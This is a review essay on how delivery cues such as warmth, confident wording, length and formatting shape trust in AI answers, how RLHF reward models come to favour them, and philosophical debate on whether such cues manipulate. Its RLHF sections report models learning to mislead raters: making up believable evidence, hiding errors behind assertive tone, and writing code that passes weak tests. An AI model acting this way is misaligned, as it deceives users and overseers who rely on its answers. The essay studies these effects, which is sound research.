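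Participants' comments help explain the result. Some enjoyed the dialect, and one user of Queer slang wrote, "I enjoy being called diva!" Others found it forced or mocking, and one speaker of African American English disliked the idea of a system using it if the programmer wasn't Black. A person's use of your dialect is some evidence that they share your experience, but a language model can produce the dialect without that experience, so it is reasonable to give the cue no weight or to distrust whoever chose it. Calling someone "diva" also goes beyond translation because it adds something the plain version did not contain, as the friendlier wording did in the library example.

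### Liking and trust compared with belief

Warmth has a clearer effect on how people rate an AI system. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 115 people, mostly students, each had 18 interactions with a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.0. The researchers varied the chatbot's warmth and competence for about half of the participants. For the rest, they varied its cognitive empathy (working out what someone else is feeling) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling). Each trait had a minimal, medium and maximal level. The table shows the change in ratings from minimal to maximal, on seven-point scales.

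| Trait | Human-likeness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1.31 | 0.60 |
| Competence | No significant effect | 2.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Affective empathy | 0.49 | No significant effect |

Nearly all of the gain from warmth and empathy came between the minimal and medium levels, so a company might gain little trust by making an already fairly friendly chatbot friendlier. The same may be true of Yazan and colleagues' assistants, since people rated even the neutral ones above the midpoint of the warmth scale.

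This experiment did not hold content fixed, because the chatbot's instructions covered what it said as well as its tone, and people chose their own questions. A chatbot told to be incompetent presumably gave worse answers, so people were right to trust it less. Each person also met all nine combinations of two traits, which made the differences easy to notice and may have exaggerated their effect. Kadambi and colleagues asked only for ratings, so their results are not evidence about whether warmth makes people believe an answer.

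Ratings can also be hard to interpret when researchers relate them only to other ratings. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, had 1,256 people use one of several versions of a financial adviser, some designed to be more humanlike than others. People who found the adviser more humanlike trusted it more and, through that trust, saw less risk in following its advice. But among people who knew a lot about finance, those who found it more humanlike saw more risk.

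Under Petty and Cacioppo's theory, we would expect novices and experts to differ in this way if a human manner works as a peripheral cue. But Reani and colleagues deliberately based their analysis on how humanlike each person found the adviser, not on which design that person had seen. Only the design was randomly assigned, so people who already trusted the adviser may have found it more humanlike for that reason.

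In the studies that kept the answers the same, seeming human or friendly did not reliably lead people to trust the AI, let alone believe it. A video presenting language models as companions made them seem more humanlike, but its viewers trusted the models' outputs less than viewers of a video presenting them as tools (4.31 against 4.77 out of 7). Users of Queer slang felt more connected to an assistant that used it than to one that didn't, but trusted it no more. Participants rated Yazan and colleagues' warm assistants almost a point warmer out of 7, but did not trust them significantly more.

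Different kinds of trust may even have opposite effects on persuasion. In the Harborview experiment, people who thought the assistant was honest and unbiased tended to move further towards its view. Among people who thought it equally honest, those who felt more comfortable and secure about relying on it tended to move less. Yazan and colleagues asked about trust after people had made their final decisions, so they can't tell whether trust influenced those decisions. But if feeling comfortable with an assistant doesn't make its arguments more convincing, that could explain why warmth added so little.

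## Delivery effects in the ratings that train AI models

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of chatbot answers, so the next model can learn a style that sways raters. Steyvers and colleagues guessed that this is one reason language models' explanations sound so sure.

### How a preference becomes an incentive

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has three steps:

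1. Raters compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices by giving every answer a score.
3. They adjust the chatbot so that it produces high-scoring answers more often.

The standard logistic model of preferences links choices to scores:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally correct answers 60% of the time. To predict this, the reward model has to score the longer answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

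Suppose also that raters can't easily check the facts, and choose a right answer over an equally long wrong one only 55% of the time. Being right then adds ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20, to an answer's score. If the effects of length and correctness are additive, a long wrong answer scores 0.21 more than a short right one.

The third step can make a chatbot strongly favor longer answers even when the ratings favor them only mildly. Developers usually penalize the chatbot, with strength λ, for moving away from the original model. Under this rule, the best-scoring chatbot's odds of writing the longer answer are the original model's odds multiplied by e^(gap/λ). With a gap of 0.41 and λ = 0.12, the factor is about 29, so a chatbot that started by writing the longer answer half the time would end up writing it 97% of the time. Training may stop well before that point, but it pushes in that direction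 throughout.

### Longer, more assertive and more convincing

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) published the first thorough study of this problem, *A Long Way to Go*. They trained small language models on three sets of preferences, which came from human raters (WebGPT), votes on a technical forum (Stack Exchange) and an automatic procedure (RLCD). The last two columns show how often simulated human annotators preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

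| Preferences | Longer answer preferred | Average length before and after training (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, normal reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

Singhal and colleagues calculated the fourth column by comparing the scores of similar-length answers from before and after training. For WebGPT, almost all of the improvement disappeared in this comparison. They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for approaching a target length, and the resulting models did about as well as those trained normally.

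These results are strong evidence that the reward models relied on length, but they don't isolate length from content. The length-only reward also changed more than the length of answers. On WebGPT, it produced answers that averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight answers from the original model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the original model discouraged padding answers with repetition, so the model learned to be more descriptive.

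Assertive wording can make raters miss errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, and asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors. The researchers checked a subset of the answers more carefully. The table shows the share of answers that the crowdworkers and the researchers each marked as containing a factual error.

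| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, although the researchers found the most errors there. The models wrote new answers for each instruction, so the content varied along with the delivery, and the cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer claims that could be wrong. But that can't explain why the crowdworkers missed so much more in the assertive answers. Judging from their percentages, the researchers checked only about 50 to 60 answers for each instruction, so the percentages are imprecise.

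Answers that people rated as more assertive also got higher quality ratings (a correlation of 0.68), while factual errors lowered quality ratings only a little. A reward model trained on such ratings could therefore give more weight to assertiveness than to accuracy. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with human feedback, was more assertive than other models at the same level of rated quality. They call this evidence preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

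Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback makes wrong answers more convincing. They used it to train one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program. They approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs after the models were trained, although correctness barely improved. The share of wrong answers about stories that people approved rose from 41–47% to 65–70%, and the share of faulty programs they approved rose from 30% to 48%.

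Much of this was a change in content. The trained story model made up more believable evidence and argued consistently for a wrong answer, whereas the original sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. The programs come closer to a delivery effect. They became harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

A later re-analysis weakens the conclusion that ordinary training has this result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original study's code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the reward models were never given the stories. Training under those conditions can make a model's answers more convincing but not more accurate. When they repeated one of the three training set-ups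 with full stories, a newer model and some other changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with human evaluators, so the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the original trained models still stands. Wen's team told them that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation. That is true of some rating work, but it limits the study's evidence to training in which neither the model nor the reward model can check the answer. With better information, the same method seems to reward accuracy.

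### Style tests since 2025

Newer studies change the style of an answer and try to leave the rest alone. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used RATE's double rewriting to produce pairs of answers that differed in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Four reward models and three language models acting as judges chose between the answers in each pair. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs, with three people per pair.

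The models preferred the list to ordinary prose in 89.5% of pairs, and the longer answer in 60.1%. Across all five features, they disagreed with the majority of the human judges 39.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because two panels of three people would also disagree about close pairs. The language-model judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

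The formatting result is the closest to a pure delivery effect, since a list can state the same benefits of exercise as a sentence. The other rewrites also changed the content. In the published examples, the longer answer adds that people should exercise for at least 30 minutes a day. The vague answer leaves out that exercise reduces visceral fat, so a judge that disliked it would be responding to missing content.

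Reward models disagreed with people about lists only around 15% of the time, so people must usually have preferred the lists too. *Judging the Judges* (2026) suggests a larger gap between models and people. Across 30 pairs of answers with the same content, two people preferred the answer formatted in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) 57% of the time on average. Four of the five language-model judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, preferred it 53% of the time.

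The paper concludes that these preferences are bias and that markdown has no real readability advantage. Thirty pairs are too few to support that conclusion, since the 95% interval for the human preference runs from roughly 40% to 75%. The judges at the top of the range almost certainly favored formatting more than people did, but people may also like it somewhat, and they have good reason to if it helps them find what they need.

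Swapping the order in which a judge sees two answers is a cleaner test because it leaves their wording unchanged. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) includes this test and another that inserts a statement that most people preferred the worse answer. In *Judging the Judges*, order had almost no effect. So language-model judges respond to some cues more than others. Similarly, the models tested by Nahar and colleagues barely responded to author labels.

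Confidence is a larger problem for reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, most of them near the top of a public ranking. They compared "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…", followed by the same answer. Hedging the correct answer made the reward models choose it over the wrong ones 22.6% less often on average.

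All five reward models significantly preferred confident wrong answers to hedged wrong answers, so training a chatbot on their scores would reward it for sounding sure whether or not it was right. A hedge indicates that an answer may be wrong, which gives a reward model that can identify the right answer some reason to prefer it without a hedge. By the same reasoning, the model should score a wrong answer higher when it is hedged.

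The effect of length now varies between reward models. Fein and colleagues had the models compare a wrong solution to a school mathematics problem with a correct one. The correct solution was either similar in length to the wrong one (171 words on average) or expanded to 477 words. The oldest model chose the correct solution no more often than chance when it was short, but usually chose it when it was long. Several newer models chose it less often when it was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length and seem to have overcorrected. However, a small language model wrote the long versions, so some may contain errors that deserved a lower score.

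### Corrections and their limits

The simplest correction leaves the ratings alone and adjusts the comparison between chatbots. A *length-controlled win rate* comes from a regression such as

log-odds that A beats B = difference in strength + β × difference in length

The analyst estimates β from many comparisons, then calculates how often A would win if the lengths were equal. Suppose, as an invented example, that A's answers are 100 words longer and win 60% of the time, and that 100 extra words add 0.30 to the log-odds of winning. A 60% win rate corresponds to log-odds of 0.41, so at equal length the log-odds are 0.41 − 0.30 = 0.11, which is a win rate of about 53%. A ranking of many chatbots can also include terms for style, such as the number of headings, list items and bold words.

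This correction fails when style and content are correlated. If the extra 100 words contained facts that raters were right to value, A loses credit for them, because the regression, like the persuasion studies, cannot separate the effect of added words from the effect of added claims. It also adjusts only for features that someone has measured. Assertiveness is hard to measure, so a chatbot that wins by hiding its errors behind a confident tone keeps its advantage. Improving the ranking also does not by itself change the reward model.

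Singhal and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of length by removing training examples until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT, the resulting reward model predicted preferences correctly only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance. On RLCD, the reward model's scores still correlated strongly with length (0.62, down from 0.67). Removing examples worked much better on Stack Exchange, where the final chatbot wrote shorter answers and beat the normally trained one 57% of the time. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward made training fail on two of the three datasets.

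A third approach trains the reward model on matched pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one of two answers in the training data used a list, people chose that answer 65.5% of the time, so reward models could easily have learned to favour lists. They added pairs in which the answer that exaggerated a feature, such as the use of lists, always lost. The reward models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and they performed about as well as before on a general test of reward models.

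Most of the disagreement remained. Making one version always lose also teaches the reward model to penalize the feature, when the aim is for the model to ignore it. With enough such pairs, a reward model might mark down a numbered list even in a recipe, the same kind of overcorrection that Fein and colleagues found for length. Labelling the pairs as ties would fit that aim better, but only if the two versions are equally useful.

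Fein and colleagues instead edited the reward model's internal activity. They took the difference between its average activity for long answers and for short ones as a "length" direction, then removed the part of each answer's activity that lay along it. Within each question's 64 candidate answers, the correlation between length and reward, ignoring its sign, fell from an average of 0.10 to 0.04. Pooling the questions could hide a length bias, because a reward model may score long answers higher on some questions and lower on others.

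The method worked less well for stated confidence, which can be informative. Fein and colleagues attached a low, medium or high confidence rating to each answer and measured the correlation between the rating a reward model preferred and whether it had picked the right answer. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one reward model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, where the confidence signal had apparently been useful. A weaker edit avoided the loss, but choosing the right strength requires questions with known answers, which are scarce for the open-ended advice that people often want from chatbots.

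### Learning a style without aiming at the rater

Wen and colleagues call their result "unintended sophistry". "Unintended" means that the developers used what they considered a normal training method and did not set out to produce a misleading model. The term does not cover whether the model had intentions of its own.

Training can produce a persuasive style without any such intention, because it makes whatever scored well more likely. Singhal and colleagues trained a model with a reward based only on length. A formula computed the score, so there was no rater to influence, yet simulated annotators preferred the resulting answers about as often as they preferred those from normal training. A model trained on human ratings could likewise have learned to write long, assertive answers without any internal representation of the people who liked them.

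Evidence of intent would have to connect the style to what the model expects of its rater. Researchers could tell a model that its next rater dislikes long answers, or checks every claim, and see whether it changes its approach. A change would not be enough to show intent, since a model can learn to adapt to different readers because adapting is rewarded. Stronger evidence would be a model finding a new way to win approval for an answer it had identified as wrong, after learning that its usual style would fail. None of the experiments on length, assertiveness or formatting tested this.

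Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at spotting flawed code from a model trained to sabotage programs, but little better than guessing on their own model. Their model may have had no comparable plan to mislead, or the detector may just not work on models trained differently.

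## Whether a delivery effect shows that reasons were bypassed

In many of the experiments described so far, people accepted more or less of what they read when only the delivery changed. It is tempting to conclude that the delivery got around their judgement. Written out, that argument needs three premises:

1. Both groups received the same arguments.
2. The cue caused them to end up with different beliefs.
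3. The cue itself gave nobody a reason to believe the conclusion.

If all three are true, some of the difference in belief did not come from reasons. A fixed-content experiment can establish the first two. People who make the argument often leave the third unstated. Randomisation can't establish it, because whether a cue is a reason depends on what people know about such cues outside the experiment.

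### When "I am sure" is evidence

Suppose that a source is right half the time, and says "I am sure" with 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. By Bayes' theorem, a reader who knows this and sees the phrase should conclude

P(right | "I am sure") = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.4 / 0.6 = 67%

The phrase should therefore raise her confidence from 50% to 67%. Its absence is also evidence, because the source omits it from 20% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, so the confidence of a reader who doesn't see it should drop to 0.1 / 0.4 = 25%. An experiment that compared the two versions could find a gap of 42 percentage points among people who reasoned perfectly.

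Now suppose that an experimenter tosses a coin to decide which answers include the phrase. Half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones then include it, so it shouldn't change the confidence of anyone who knows about the coin. Participants usually don't know. Someone who thinks it equally likely that the phrase is the source's own or was added by a coin toss should average the rates for the two cases, which gives 65% for right answers and 45% for wrong ones, and put the chance that the answer is right at 59%. It can therefore be reasonable for participants to respond to the phrase, even though the experimenter knows that it is uninformative in this study.

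Bayes' theorem also limits how far readers should move. The ratio of 80% to 40%, called the phrase's *likelihood ratio*, is 2, so the phrase doubles the odds that the answer is right. Readers who went from 50% to 85% would be treating it as nearly six times as common with right answers as with wrong ones. They would be responding to evidence, but much too strongly. The figures that Rathi and colleagues reported for English questions give strong wording a likelihood ratio of a little under 2 for GPT-4o and slightly below 1 for the larger Llama model, so doubling the odds would have been about right for GPT-4o and a mistake for Llama.

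Cues often have larger effects on people who have examined the arguments less, as both theories of persuasion predict. People who use cues as evidence would show this pattern too. By the same calculation, "I am sure" adds 17 points for someone who starts at 50%, but only 5 for someone who has studied the arguments and is already 90% confident. The pattern therefore doesn't indicate that anything bypassed people's reasons.

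### What else a label changes

A label is harder to assess than a phrase because it can change several beliefs at once. Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Devin Caughey described the general problem in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (2018). Two versions of a scenario are *information equivalent* if people hold the same beliefs about its background features in both. Versions often aren't equivalent. If researchers describe an imaginary country as a democracy, for instance, people also change their beliefs about where it is.

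Labels that name a human expert and an AI are unlikely to be information equivalent. Readers may assume that the two authors differ in accuracy, motive or effort. Todasco and Cesare's readers, for example, guessed that a story had taken a human far longer to write than an AI. Such assumptions may be wrong, but anyone who holds them has a reason to respond to the label. The assumptions are part of the label's effect, but they undermine the inference that a delivery effect shows reasons were bypassed.

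Researchers could estimate how large an effect these assumptions would justify. Suppose a separate group of people expects human experts to be right about 80% of claims like the ones in the study, and AI systems about 70%. Readers who can't check a claim should then be 10 percentage points more confident in it when it's attributed to a human expert. If the measured gap is 18 points, expected accuracy leaves 8 points unexplained. Those could come from a liking for human authors, or from beliefs that the accuracy question didn't capture.

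Stating the background facts outright also helps, for example by telling every reader that a fact-checker found no errors in the text. Dafoe and colleagues found that this makes beliefs about the stated facts and closely related ones more even across conditions, but not beliefs about other facts.

### Levy's argument that cues give reasons

The philosopher Neil Levy thinks the third premise is false for most cues. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019), he argues that well-designed nudges give people reasons rather than bypassing their reasoning. A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any options, for example by making one pension plan the default. Levy has since extended the argument to experiments on cues in general, which he thinks give participants more evidence than the experimenters intend.

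Most of this is *higher-order evidence*, or evidence about evidence, and it comes mainly from other people's opinions. Candidates listed higher on a ballot paper get slightly more votes, even where the order is alphabetical or drawn at random. Levy points out that people often put the best or most important things first, as they would when listing their ten favourite restaurants, so a voter who knows little about the candidates may treat the order as a recommendation. Levy also notes that ballot order matters only for voters who find the choice difficult.

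Another of Levy's examples is close to a fixed-content experiment. Aberegg, Haponik and Terry described a patient to lung specialists, 54% of whom ordered a CT scan. Other specialists read the same description but were told that a scan had already been ordered, and 71% of them let it go ahead. The researchers thought the existing order should have been irrelevant. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is evidence about what the patient needs. That is plausible, but the specialists may also have simply left the existing order alone. Telling some of them that the order was a clerical error would help separate these explanations, because the order would still be in place but would no longer be evidence.

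Levy accepts the objection that the order of names on a ballot is not really a recommendation, and says that the process misfires in such cases. In his view, a mental process counts as reasoning if its function is to respond appropriately to reasons. It can have that function and still go wrong, just as careful deliberation goes wrong when someone starts from false information.

By this standard, even the effect of letter colour on belief might count as reasoning, if people have learned that easily read statements tend to be true. But Levy allows that some influences, perhaps including priming, may work without giving reasons.

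His argument also doesn't settle how much weight a cue deserves. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a reviewer of his book *Bad Beliefs* accepts that nearly everyone has to defer to others on complex scientific questions, but says Levy still has to explain why it is rational for climate change deniers to give some testimony so much more weight than other testimony. The same question arises for a confident tone, which may be some evidence but deserve less weight than people give it. Replying to a symposium on the book, Levy maintains that people form bad beliefs in a largely rational way, but acknowledges gaps in his account.

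### Replies from theorists of manipulation

Many theorists of manipulation could accept much of this, because their definitions don't require an influence to bypass reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Claudia Mills's view that a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. In *Manipulation* (2025), Robert Noggle develops a more general theory, on which manipulation works by inducing a mistake. The mistake can be a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or an unwarranted emotion. It can also be a choice against one's better judgement, which is how he explains nagging and other kinds of pressure.

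Noggle's *Manipulation, salience, and nudges* (2018) gives a usable standard for delivery cues. He argues that a nudge that makes a fact more noticeable is manipulative if it makes the fact more prominent than its relevance to the decision warrants, but not if it merely highlights something true and important. By analogy, a confident phrase would be acceptable if it raised people's confidence by about as much as it should.

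If the source uses "I am sure" as in the earlier example, readers who move to 67% because of the phrase have made no mistake. If a company adds the phrase to every answer, the phrase's likelihood ratio falls to 1. Readers who haven't noticed the change still move to 67%, and their extra confidence is a mistake the company caused. Noggle's theory would count this as manipulation, at least if the company meant to do it. Levy would object too, since he thinks badly designed nudges undermine autonomy by giving people bad reasons, much as lies do. The remaining disagreement is whether the phrase bypassed the readers' reasoning or misled it.

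That disagreement affects what the company would need to do. If people followed the phrase because they took it for evidence, telling them that it appears on every answer should stop them. If it worked on them in some other way, this might achieve little, and the company would have to remove the phrase.

A company can also act badly even if its users' reasoning is sound. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Michael Klenk thinks that manipulators influence people without caring whether their method reveals reasons to those people. A company that tests several tones and keeps the one that wins the most agreement fits this description, including when every user responds sensibly to the tone.

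The company also can't excuse itself by saying that every answer has to have some tone. The Encyclopedia rejects a similar defence of nudges with the example of a crowded subway car, where passengers can't avoid bumping into one another. A man on his way to a job interview still isn't entitled to bump a rival candidate out of the door on purpose.

### Tests that separate the two readings

Experiments can't decide what should count as reasoning. They can test whether a cue's effect depends on people having grounds to think it informative.

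| Test | If people use the cue as evidence | If the cue bypasses reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that the cue was random | The effect disappears | The effect remains |
| Show people the source's record | The effect follows the record and can reverse | The effect is the same whatever the record |
| Pay people for accuracy | The effect remains if they can't check the answer | The effect shrinks if carelessness caused it |
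| Compare good and bad arguments | Both gain similar support | Bad arguments gain more if the cue hides their flaws |
| Ask people whether the cue should count | They stand by its influence | They reject it and revise their answers |

The most direct test is to tell people about the coin toss. If the experiment varies a source label, this means telling them that the label may be false. The experiment also needs a group who aren't told, and a check on whether people believed what they were told.

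Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cue raises belief by 6 points among people who don't know it is random and by 2 points among people who have been told, 20% of whom didn't believe it. If the disbelievers responded as the first group did, they account for 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 of the 2 points. The remaining 0.8 comes from the 80% who did believe it, so the effect among them is 0.8 / 0.8 = 1 point, a sixth of the original effect. This would be good evidence of bypassing, because these people know the cue is uninformative and so their response to it doesn't depend on any reason they have, whatever the function of the process that produces it.

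Researchers would need an equivalence test to conclude that the effect had disappeared. People may also overcorrect when warned about a cue, as Oppenheimer's students seem to have done with faint print.

An experiment could show people the source's record instead of giving them an explicit warning. Every version of the record would list 40 earlier answers, of which 20 were right and 24 included "I am sure". The versions would differ only in how many of those 24 answers were right, which would be 16, 12 or 8. People who used the phrase as evidence should then put the chance that a new answer containing it is right at 67%, 50% or 33%, respectively.

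Earlier results suggest that some cues would pass this test. Adults stopped preferring a confident witness once they learned that she had been wrong, and Unkelbach's training reversed the effect of colour contrast on belief. People can learn this without being aware of it, so these results are better evidence that people's responses depend on how informative a cue is than that people deliberately weigh the cue.

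Paying people for accuracy doesn't clearly separate the two readings. A bonus encourages people to study the arguments and to say what they really think. If it shrinks the effect, people may have been careless without it, or they may have been using the cue sensibly and relied on it less after studying the arguments. When they can't check the answer, a bonus may change nothing on either reading, and in Yin and colleagues' speed-dating experiment it made no significant difference. Payment is more useful combined with the coin toss, because people who give up money to follow a phrase they know is random can hardly be using it as evidence.

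Comparing good and bad arguments can detect one kind of bypassing, in which a cue stops people from noticing flaws. In a study by Nahar and colleagues, human labels raised ratings of fallacious comments but not of sound ones, which fits this pattern.

Comparing changes in percentage points can be misleading. Suppose a reader thinks the conclusion of a strong argument is 80% likely and that of a weak one 30% likely. A cue that doubles the odds of both should raise her estimates to 89% and 46%. The weak argument gains 16 points and the strong one only 9, although she gave the cue the same weight each time. Researchers should therefore compare changes in odds as well as in percentages. But a cue that raises the odds of both arguments equally may still not be working as evidence, since a pleasant association with the author could have the same effect.

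The last test comes from the philosopher John Doris, who thinks that an influence on someone's action undermines her agency if she would not recognise it as a reason for acting that way. Levy objects that people may be poor judges of this. A voter might be embarrassed to learn that ballot order had swayed her, even if she had sensibly taken it for a recommendation. People might also defend an influence to avoid looking foolish. Letting them revise their answers would therefore be better than relying on their opinion of the cue.

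If a cue has changed what people perceive, revising their answer may not be enough to correct for it. Mitrevska and colleagues point out that viewers can discount a label that affects only what they report about a face, but can't notice a label's effect on how they see it. In their experiment with 30 people, a brain response that they associate with re-evaluation was larger for faces with a false label than for faces with none, while a response linked to emotional engagement did not differ. This is preliminary evidence that labels affect how people process a face, but it doesn't establish that the faces looked different to them.

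### What a null result leaves open

Finding that delivery makes no difference doesn't show that people weighed the reasons. The cue may have told them nothing new, as with the AI label in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. Disclosing the chatbot's instructions in that experiment did reduce persuasion. Or the content may have influenced both groups in a way that had little to do with its merits.

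The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear about a 90% survival rate than about a 10% fatality rate. An experiment that gives every patient the survival rate can't detect this influence by varying who they believe wrote the text. If half believe that a doctor wrote it and half that an AI did, and equal numbers in each group choose the operation, the delivery effect is zero, even though the more favourable wording may have influenced both groups.

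Flattery can go unnoticed in the same way. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, a plain AI label had no detectable effect on how people responded to a sycophantic chatbot, but this is not evidence that they judged their own behaviour on the merits. The same applies to content that makes false claims or gives only the true facts that support one side.

Researchers have to vary the reasons to find out whether people respond to them. Suppose strong arguments raise support by 12 points and weak ones by 11, whichever label they carry. The delivery effect is zero, and people barely distinguished strong arguments from weak ones. If the weak arguments had raised support by only 2 points, the delivery effect would still be zero, but the quality of the arguments would clearly have mattered.

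An experiment can find that people kept following a phrase after learning it was random, or that they trusted it three times as much as the source's record justified. Neither finding depends on a clear line between responding to reasons and responding to cues, so both could hold even if no such line exists because all reasoning uses shortcuts.
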